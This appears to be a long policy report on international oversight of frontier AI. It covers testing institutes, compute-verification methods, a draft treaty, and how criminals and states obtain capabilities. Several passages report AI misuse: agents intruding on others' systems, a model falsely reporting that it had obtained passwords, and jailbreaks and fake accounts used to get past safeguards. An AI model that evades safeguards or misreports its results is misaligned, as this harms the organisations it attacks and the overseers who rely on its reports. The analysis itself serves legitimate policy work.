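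Existing laws might not have covered the case. California's law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. Even if the law applied, the report would go to California's government, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government. A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whether or not it did damage, and require the developer to tell the affected organisation as well as its regulator.

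A broad rule would produce many trivial reports. That seems tolerable, because a regulator can sort minor incidents from serious ones and look for patterns that one company would miss, but someone has to do that work. Britain has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, but most countries have nothing similar.

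### Would more money, legal rights or shared tests close the gap?

Higher pay is probably the cheapest way to improve a body that already works well. AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but its job adverts have offered up to about £145,000, while Anthropic has advertised research jobs in London at more than £200,000 before shares. Paying 100 technical staff an extra £150,000 each would cost £15 million a year before taxes and pensions, less than a quarter of AISI's budget. Voters may dislike officials earning far more than the prime minister, but the government would struggle to buy as much expertise in any other way.

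CAISI needs more than better salaries. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would bring its funding level with AISI's, but good researchers may still stay away if directors keep leaving and staff can't publish.

A legal right of access would stop a developer from refusing a test or withdrawing cooperation after a bad result. It would not stop the developer's home government from blocking access, which was the EU's problem with Mythos. The EU's wait for access began before its enforcement powers did, so the case did not fully test them. But even with a legal right to test a model, European officials would have trouble doing so if the US government forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access.

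Governments could also share the work. A small country could rely on Britain's test of a model instead of paying for its own, and the developer would have to prepare only one secure test site. But a mistake in that test would affect every country that relied on it. If each institute's test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two institutes with completely independent methods would both miss it only 4% of the time, but two using the same method could both miss it up to 20% of the time. Institutes should therefore share access and results while keeping some of their methods different.

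### Could private evaluators do the work?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licence of any that failed.

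Private regulators could match the companies' salaries, which would address the pay problem. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so a developer would not have to deal with dozens of separate regulators.

But a company might choose the most lenient firm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient firms by measuring results. That could work for driverless cars, which have enough accidents to count, but it would work badly for an engineered pandemic, because a lenient firm and a strict one could both have perfect records until the first disaster.

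For frontier AI, it would be safer to license private firms to evaluate models and let governments set the rules. A public body could choose which firm evaluates each developer's models and repeat some of the firm's tests, much as in the Gujarat experiment with auditors. The EU AI Office has taken a first step with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office also asks experts how to evaluate models from inside a company.

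### Using AI to check AI

Public testers already need AI to review their own test results. Ten attempts at the 32-step attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, can produce a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need 25 years to read them. Much of this is text the model processes repeatedly, but reading even a tenth of it would take two and a half years.

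Checking only the final answer is much quicker, but it can miss serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that an agent might book the right flight and still make a huge mistake in the process. After its July accident, AISI used automated scanning and expert review to search all 122 runs.

AI could also suggest weaknesses to look for and write new test tasks to replace those that are no longer useful. It should get faster as the models being tested improve, whereas the number of civil servants does not grow with them. But the best models for checking come from the same few developers as the models being checked, and may share their blind spots. The institutes' joint test showed that AI graders and human reviewers can disagree. Testers should use models from more than one developer and have people read a random sample of the records, including some that the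 AI has marked as harmless.

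## Could countries check that others keep to an agreed limit?

Countries cannot yet reliably check what developers do inside one another's data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think countries could do so after about five years of serious effort. Inspectors would also have to find any data centres that a government had hidden. Very large ones are hard to conceal, but developers need fewer chips each year to train an equally good model, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

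### Why inspectors would start with chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. An engineer can copy data or an algorithm in minutes, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so the sites are large and use a lot of electricity.

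China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This makes counting chips harder, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of inspection that builds on chip counting. Chips would keep occasional records of their activity, developers would keep records of each training run, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock. The system would not affect personal computers. Shavit acknowledged that it could not cover small training runs, and that once someone had trained a forbidden model, others could copy it without detection.

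### From chip registers to whistleblowers

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. No international register exists, but Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

One way to keep a register accurate is to time a chip's replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 200 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

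States would also declare their data centres. They could easily lie, so declarations would be useful mainly because inspectors could compare them with other evidence. Inspectors could visit the site, count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and demand access to suspicious buildings elsewhere, much as nuclear inspectors do. But a visit would not show what the chips are being used for, since, as Shavit points out, a developer can train a beneficial model and a criminal one on identical hardware.

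Countries can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres. A data centre that uses 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs cooling equipment that is unusual on such a small building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are of limited help, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

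That test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better with classified methods. But nobody in the test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government determined to conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, records of training runs could show how the chips have been used. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights held in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector then picks chips at random and checks whether repeating part of the training described in the transcript produces the saved weights.

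Inspectors would not have to check many chips. Suppose a developer owns a million and secretly uses 145,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 20 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one that was used. In the race game, even a modest penalty would deter cheating if the chance of detection were that high. But sampling would fail if the chips' records were false or the run used chips missing from the register.

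Inspectors could use separate devices to check the records and look for work the developer had not declared. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording all the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The method would not need special features in the AI chips, but it cannot monitor a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

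Mechanisms built into the chips could give inspectors the most information. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed calculation on private data and see only the result. Future chips could also count their own operations or stop working when a licence expires. However, the Chinese government would have to trust a component designed by an American company, or vice versa, and nobody can examine an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it. External devices avoid some of this problem because they can use older, simpler chips that the two countries make or inspect together.

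Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A secret frontier project would require engineers, builders and electricians, any of whom might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider such programmes ready to use but uncertain in effect, because their success depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. A state that imprisons leakers can more easily keep a project secret. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

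| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | No international register; researchers can trace most chips to an owner | Perhaps a million chips unaccounted for |
| Declarations and inspections | Ready to use | Show where chips are, not what they are doing |
| Satellites and electricity records | Ready to use | Poor at finding sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Training records and partial re-runs | Research designs | A developer might forge convincing records |
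| Network taps and power sensors | Research designs; some parts already exist | No proven protection against state hackers |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Confidential computing exists; stronger controls do not | Countries may not trust the manufacturer |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Ready to use | Depend on people talking or making mistakes |

Estimates of how long the missing parts would take vary widely. Harack and colleagues think countries might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months of focused work. Mechanisms inside chips would take longer. Even after someone had designed one that governments would accept, factories would need several years to make enough new chips to provide a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a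 competent state that feared being caught. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two.

The "several months" estimate seems optimistic for anything a government would rely on for its security. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get round both the external devices and the chip mechanisms until researchers solve some open problems, including how to detect data designed to fool a partial re-run. The five-year estimate counts from the start of a serious effort, so it doesn't mean the system will be ready in 2030.

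### How efficiency undermines a fixed limit

Suppose countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and a developer secretly plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ over 100 days, the developer needs about 145,000 chips to finish in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, they would use roughly 200 megawatts, which is twenty times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

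The developer could make the project less visible by using a quarter of the chips for four times as long. It could also split them among 30 sites, each using less than 7 megawatts. Scattered chips normally train a model less efficiently because they have to exchange so much data, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will largely solve this problem.

Efficiency gains would help a cheater even more. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an equally capable model would need a ninth as much compute after two years, or about 16,000 chips and 23 megawatts for 100 days. After four years it would need about 1,800 chips and 2.5 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss a facility that small.

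A fixed threshold also stops blocking models of a given capability as training becomes more efficient. The original run was five times the limit. If efficiency triples each year, a run producing an equally capable model would be legal after about 18 months, and inspectors could truthfully report full compliance.

States could keep the same abilities off limits by lowering the threshold threefold each year. But they would then have to inspect smaller companies and eventually universities, and hidden sites once too small to matter would become dangerous. The compute needed may also fall in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' normal progress. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest a similar saving in the eight months between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although one pair of models doesn't establish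 a trend.

### The strictest draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that AI much more intelligent than people would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models. The draft's main limits are:

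- nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list;
- nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further;
- any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

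Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 66 times the MIRI draft's upper limit on compute to train GPT-5. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals with higher limits, one of 10²⁵ FLOP and two of 10²⁷ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide cap before the MIRI draft did, and it also drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities where necessary. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft would also ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, because training efficiency has been tripling each year. If efficiency kept rising anyway, the head of the treaty's technical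 body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change.

The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's executive council, and both would have to approve every major decision. If a country broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions or trade restrictions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first.

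The council's consensus rule is a serious weakness. Inspectors would need the council's agreement to enter a suspicious site, so the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada and China could veto one in Xinjiang. Although a veto would look incriminating and each country would continue to gather its own intelligence, the two countries most able to break the treaty could still keep inspectors out. A better draft would let either country demand a limited number of inspections on the other's territory without a vote.

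The limit of 16 H100s would also be very hard to enforce. The drafters expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult. By their figures, 16 H100s could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks, so a group could break that limit with equipment small enough to escape monitoring. Reaching the 10²⁴ limit for a new model would take the same chips two years.

The drafters believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately. They assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so controlling training would be enough. That assumption looks weaker a year later, now that METR has very tentatively attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research. A treaty signed today would probably also have to control what finished models do, which the drafters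 say would require much more intrusive checks.

### Inspectors could learn too much

A developer's code and weights are among its most valuable possessions, and a military data centre may hold plans and intelligence that no government would show a rival. The MIRI draft would make these secrets harder to protect, because inspectors would have access to the code and data behind every monitored run, and the treaty's technical body would pass all its information to the US and Chinese governments. A complete halt would make some commercial secrets less valuable, since nobody could legally use them to build a better model, but they would keep their value under a looser limit that let companies go on competing.

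Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a run without showing anyone the data:

1. During training, trusted equipment computes a short digital fingerprint of the code and data. Any later change to them would produce a different fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the originals from it.
2. The developer later sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
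3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprint and run agreed tests on them.
4. The inspectors receive only the results, such as whether the run stayed within the limit.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The basic cryptography is mature, but nobody has built a neutral data centre of this kind. It would be a prime target for spies, including those of the two countries guarding it. Companies may also resist long before one is built, given that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in a METR review it had invited.

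Military sites are even harder to check. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. That is a reasonable compromise, but a government planning to cheat would put its secret project where inspections are weakest. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors could count chips without seeing missiles. Governments could do this now, before agreeing on any treaty.

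Secrecy is therefore a strong objection to inspecting code and data with today's tools, but a much weaker objection to counting chips, since an inspector can count them without learning what a model does.

### Models can improve after training

A limit on training compute doesn't cover everything that makes a model capable. Developers can give a finished model better tools, write better instructions for it or let it work longer on each problem. They can also train it further with much less compute, for example through distillation. A country could obey the limit on new models and still make large gains in capability.

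The MIRI draft addresses part of this objection by limiting further training and restricting research. Its definition of training excludes improvements to a model's instructions, which don't change its weights. The research ban also has a serious gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot prevent a secret team from developing better algorithms in a small, unmonitored data centre. Monitoring can stop the team from using those algorithms on monitored chips, which under most proposals would include those in all the largest data centres. That would slow the team down, but the team would still have the algorithms if the agreement collapsed.

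The same paper suggests scanning people's conversations with AI systems to detect forbidden research. Companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, but checking every conversation on behalf of an international body would intrude heavily on privacy. It would also require a clear line between forbidden AI research and ordinary programming, which often look alike.

A better response is to combine a compute limit with regular tests of what models can do. Inspectors would use the limit to decide where to look, and the tests would show whether a smaller model had become dangerous. The MIRI draft includes such tests, and the technical body could lower its thresholds in response to the results. Institutes would still have to keep their tests difficult enough, a problem AISI already has.

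### A state could prepare to break out

A country could obey the agreement for years while it gathered the chips, staff and plans for a sudden race. If it already had 145,000 suitable chips, it could expel the inspectors and finish the example run in 100 days. A million chips working equally efficiently would finish it in about two weeks. Other governments would have very little time to agree on sanctions, let alone wait for them to work.

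Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI in the meantime. Their draft would instead have chips kept under guard in known places, and it allows limits on production. They also mention stronger options, such as placing important data centres in third countries or fitting American and Chinese clusters with switches that would let either government permanently disable the other's.

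Mutual shutdown switches would deter a breakout better than sanctions because they would act within seconds. But they would also let either government shut down much of the other's economy, and any hacker who stole the codes could do the same. Data centres in third countries seem less dangerous, although an army might refuse to rely on computers that a foreign government could seize.

None of these measures would affect hidden chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's total, while others argue that an old secret stock matters less each year because new chips soon far outnumber it. Scher and colleagues have the stronger argument as long as efficiency keeps improving, since a stock too small for a frontier model today may be large enough in three years. A register is therefore much more useful if countries start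 it early, before there are millions more chips to trace.

### A modest agreement would need much less

If countries agreed only to warn one another within 72 hours of discovering a serious AI incident, no inspector would need to enter a data centre. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse that knowledge.

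Nobody could prove that a country had reported every incident. That matters less than it would for a limit on training, because a state gains much less by hiding an accident than by secretly building the world's most powerful model. Victims and independent researchers can also expose some omissions, as Transluce did with the intrusions that OpenAI had missed. The US-China incident channel could therefore work without waiting for new chips.

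However, a country could report every incident and still develop AI as fast as it liked. A middle course would be a shared register of data centres with more than 100,000 H100s or equivalent chips. Sites this large are hard to hide, and companies already publicise many of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using export controls to try out methods that a later agreement might need. For example, the United States could time the replies of chips it had sold abroad and compare the results with what inspectors found on visits. If the two disagreed, governments would learn about the problem before their security depended on the method.

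## What can oversight do about criminals and states that do not follow the rules?

Rules for frontier AI bind the companies that obey them, and critics object that this could leave everyone else less safe. They argue that criminals and hostile governments will get capable AI anyway, from sources the rules do not reach, while the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids will get weaker tools, or get them later, because they follow the rules. A rule is useless if the critics are right only about the attackers, and harmful if they are also right about the defenders.

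Two episodes from 2026 support the second part. Hugging Face relied on a less restricted Chinese model when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The suspension of Mythos 5 took the model away from organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Whether the first part is true depends on how outsiders get the capability. There are four main routes:

| Route | Rules that could reach it | What those rules miss |
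|---|---|---|
| Misusing a model that a developer hosts | Monitoring, identity checks, duties to share warnings | Attackers with false or stolen identities |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Tests before release; a power to delay or refuse publication | Every copy made after release |
| Stealing or distilling a closed model | Security standards for developers; checks on suspicious accounts | The best spy agencies; companies that foreign courts cannot reach |
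| Building a model with state resources | Chip export controls; a treaty that the state joins | Chips the state already has or makes; secret military projects |

### Misusing a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, study suspicious activity and close accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a spying operation that had used its model Claude. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords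 that did not work.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later, more difficult stages of their operations. About two-thirds of the accounts had used it to write malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail to study, so the proportion may be quite different among attackers in general.

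Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the months up to August, reports that a group it links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, a criminal used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the hacking cases as existing kinds of attack made cheaper. That is still a serious change, because a shortage of skilled people used to limit how many organisations a gang could attack at once.

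Police and security agencies expected something like this. Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote in its March 2025 threat assessment that AI was making organised crime more efficient and harder to detect. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In the cases Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. But the forecast could soon prove wrong, since Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on its own in April 2026.

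Most of the detailed evidence comes from one company and concerns attackers it caught, so it can't show how many others went unnoticed. But it is evidence that rules sometimes affect criminals. Attackers set up false accounts and steal customers' access keys to use Claude, which they would have little reason to do if a free model worked just as well.

Governments could require every developer to check the identities of its heaviest users, watch for misuse and warn other developers about the accounts it bans. Warnings matter because some criminals use several companies' models for different parts of the same scheme. Identity checks would help less against stolen keys, because the thief looks like a paying customer to the developer. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks.

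### Downloading an open-weight model

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no account that a developer could suspend. The main protection is that these models trail the best closed ones, by about four months on Epoch AI's index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average score gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

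AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

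The gap may have stopped closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag in October using Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, but with different tests from AISI's. A joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

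Open models are also much cheaper, which partly makes up for the lag. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models break into two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder simulation, they achieved 27 and 21 of the 31 objectives. Each attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model, so a criminal could try at least five times with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with OpenAI's.

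The law can most easily affect an open model before its developer publishes the weights. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds and said it had added several layers of protection. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying a delay this way.

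The protections did not hold up well after release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64–100% of attempts, while none of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have found much the same with other open models. GLM-5.2's safeguards barely hindered AISI, and Kimi K3 complied with requests from the British and American testers for help with offensive hacking.

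China could require its developers' models to pass a test before publication. The United States could do the same for American developers, but the White House's voluntary review does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither government could do much about the other's developers without an agreement.

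Some American policymakers have instead discussed restricting Chinese models, and Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese developers worry about a ban on their open models. The critics' objection would apply almost fully to such a ban, because an American hospital would have to stop using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its systems while a ransomware gang would keep its copy.

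People also disagree about how much damage open release does. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for a costly change in how the industry handles software. The October disclosures don't settle the question, because AI also helps defenders find more flaws, so part of the rise could reflect successful defence.

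### What a head start buys

A lag is useful only if defenders get the capability first. Suppose an open model will match a new closed one in six months, and defenders need four months to find and fix the most serious flaws. If they get access immediately, they finish with two months to spare. If they get it after three months, attackers have a month to exploit unfixed flaws.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies a head start through Project Glasswing, which let them use Mythos Preview before any general release. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They consider GLM-5.3 the first comparable model without meaningful safeguards, which makes the head start about five months.

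Glasswing's members commonly found flaws before, so its effect has to be measured against how many they would have found without it. According to a social media post that Mediafax reproduces, one study compared 13 members with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The members disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The increase was about 40% when the study compared them with 26 large companies from outside China. The smaller figure seems fairer because those companies probably resemble the members more closely. Even that could be too high, because Anthropic chose the members and may have picked companies that were already improving their security.

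OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It places fewer restrictions on defenders who have verified their identity, and organisations now apply through a scheme called Daybreak. In November OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities that it trained to stay within the limits a user sets. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco are among the first users. Their interest suggests that the model is useful, but it doesn't show that their products have become safer.

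A security fix also has to reach the people who use the software. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a popular browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it. A critic of open release told The Next Web that hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week.

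The Glasswing members in that study are all large American companies. A bank in Barbados benefits when Microsoft repairs software it uses, but there may be nobody checking the local programs that only Barbadian banks use. International oversight could help at fairly little cost. For example, the network of AI institutes could nominate trusted defenders in each region, and developers could give them access at the same time as they give it to American companies.

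### Stealing or copying a closed model

There is no well-known case of a leading closed model's weights being stolen, though a version of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, as anyone can with an open model. Security rules for developers bind only companies that obey the law, but they help keep those companies' models from criminals and hostile states. The best spy agencies may still steal the weights. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies.

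Distillation is easier than theft because it needs only a model's answers. It is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper model when the owner allows it. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing it secretly, through thousands of fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July |
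| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total, for example, was less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from resellers and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company.

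DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation of this kind, from OpenAI, when *Nature* published the company's paper on its R1 model in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although its web data might have contained some. That response does not address the newer models or Anthropic's evidence. Others reply that American companies also trained on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't excuse using fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

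Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's attributions, which rest on its own account data, and the company benefits if Washington treats its Chinese competitors as thieves. The effect of distillation is also uncertain. Anthropic says a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without inheriting any safeguards. But The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so badly on the hardest hacking tasks, so copying answers may not be enough to catch up.

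American courts have little power over Chinese companies, but rules for American developers can still make their models harder to copy. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker protection. If that account is right, how much a copier can get depends on the least protected leading model. That is a good argument for a common minimum standard, since a developer gains little from protecting its model well if a rival does not.

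### Governments exempt themselves

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe convention has similar exemptions, and the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military uses. This is understandable, since armies do not want foreign inspectors to learn what their systems can do. But it often leaves governments free to ignore their own rules in the uses most likely to kill people.

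Governments may punish a company for sticking to its own rules. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. Whatever the merits of the restrictions, the dispute shows that a developer's safety policy may give little protection against the developer's own government.

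States are also among the attackers. Anthropic blames a group sponsored by China for the GTG-1002 campaign and links another to Russia. Any treaty that worked would have to include China, so membership would not reliably show which states follow the rules. A state could also sign a treaty and then violate it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

Armies and spies often use civilian models, so civilian rules still affect them indirectly. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a state-backed group used Claude, an American company's public product. Anthropic also describes a user, probably connected with the Chinese military, who gave surveillance data to what seemed to be Moonshot's model, while Moonshot was secretly passing the requests to Claude. A better safeguard on Claude would have affected both users. It would not affect a model that an army trained for itself, and the remaining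 option in that case is to limit the resources the army can use for training.

### Do chip controls slow a state down?

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, partly to stop buyers from getting round the limits by combining many smaller chips. The official purpose is to slow China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The controls also restrict Chinese civilians, because armies and hospitals can use the same chips.

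Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of cloud companies including Oracle and Google. According to Business Standard, the think tank IFP says capacity rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

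The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

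The rule does several other things:

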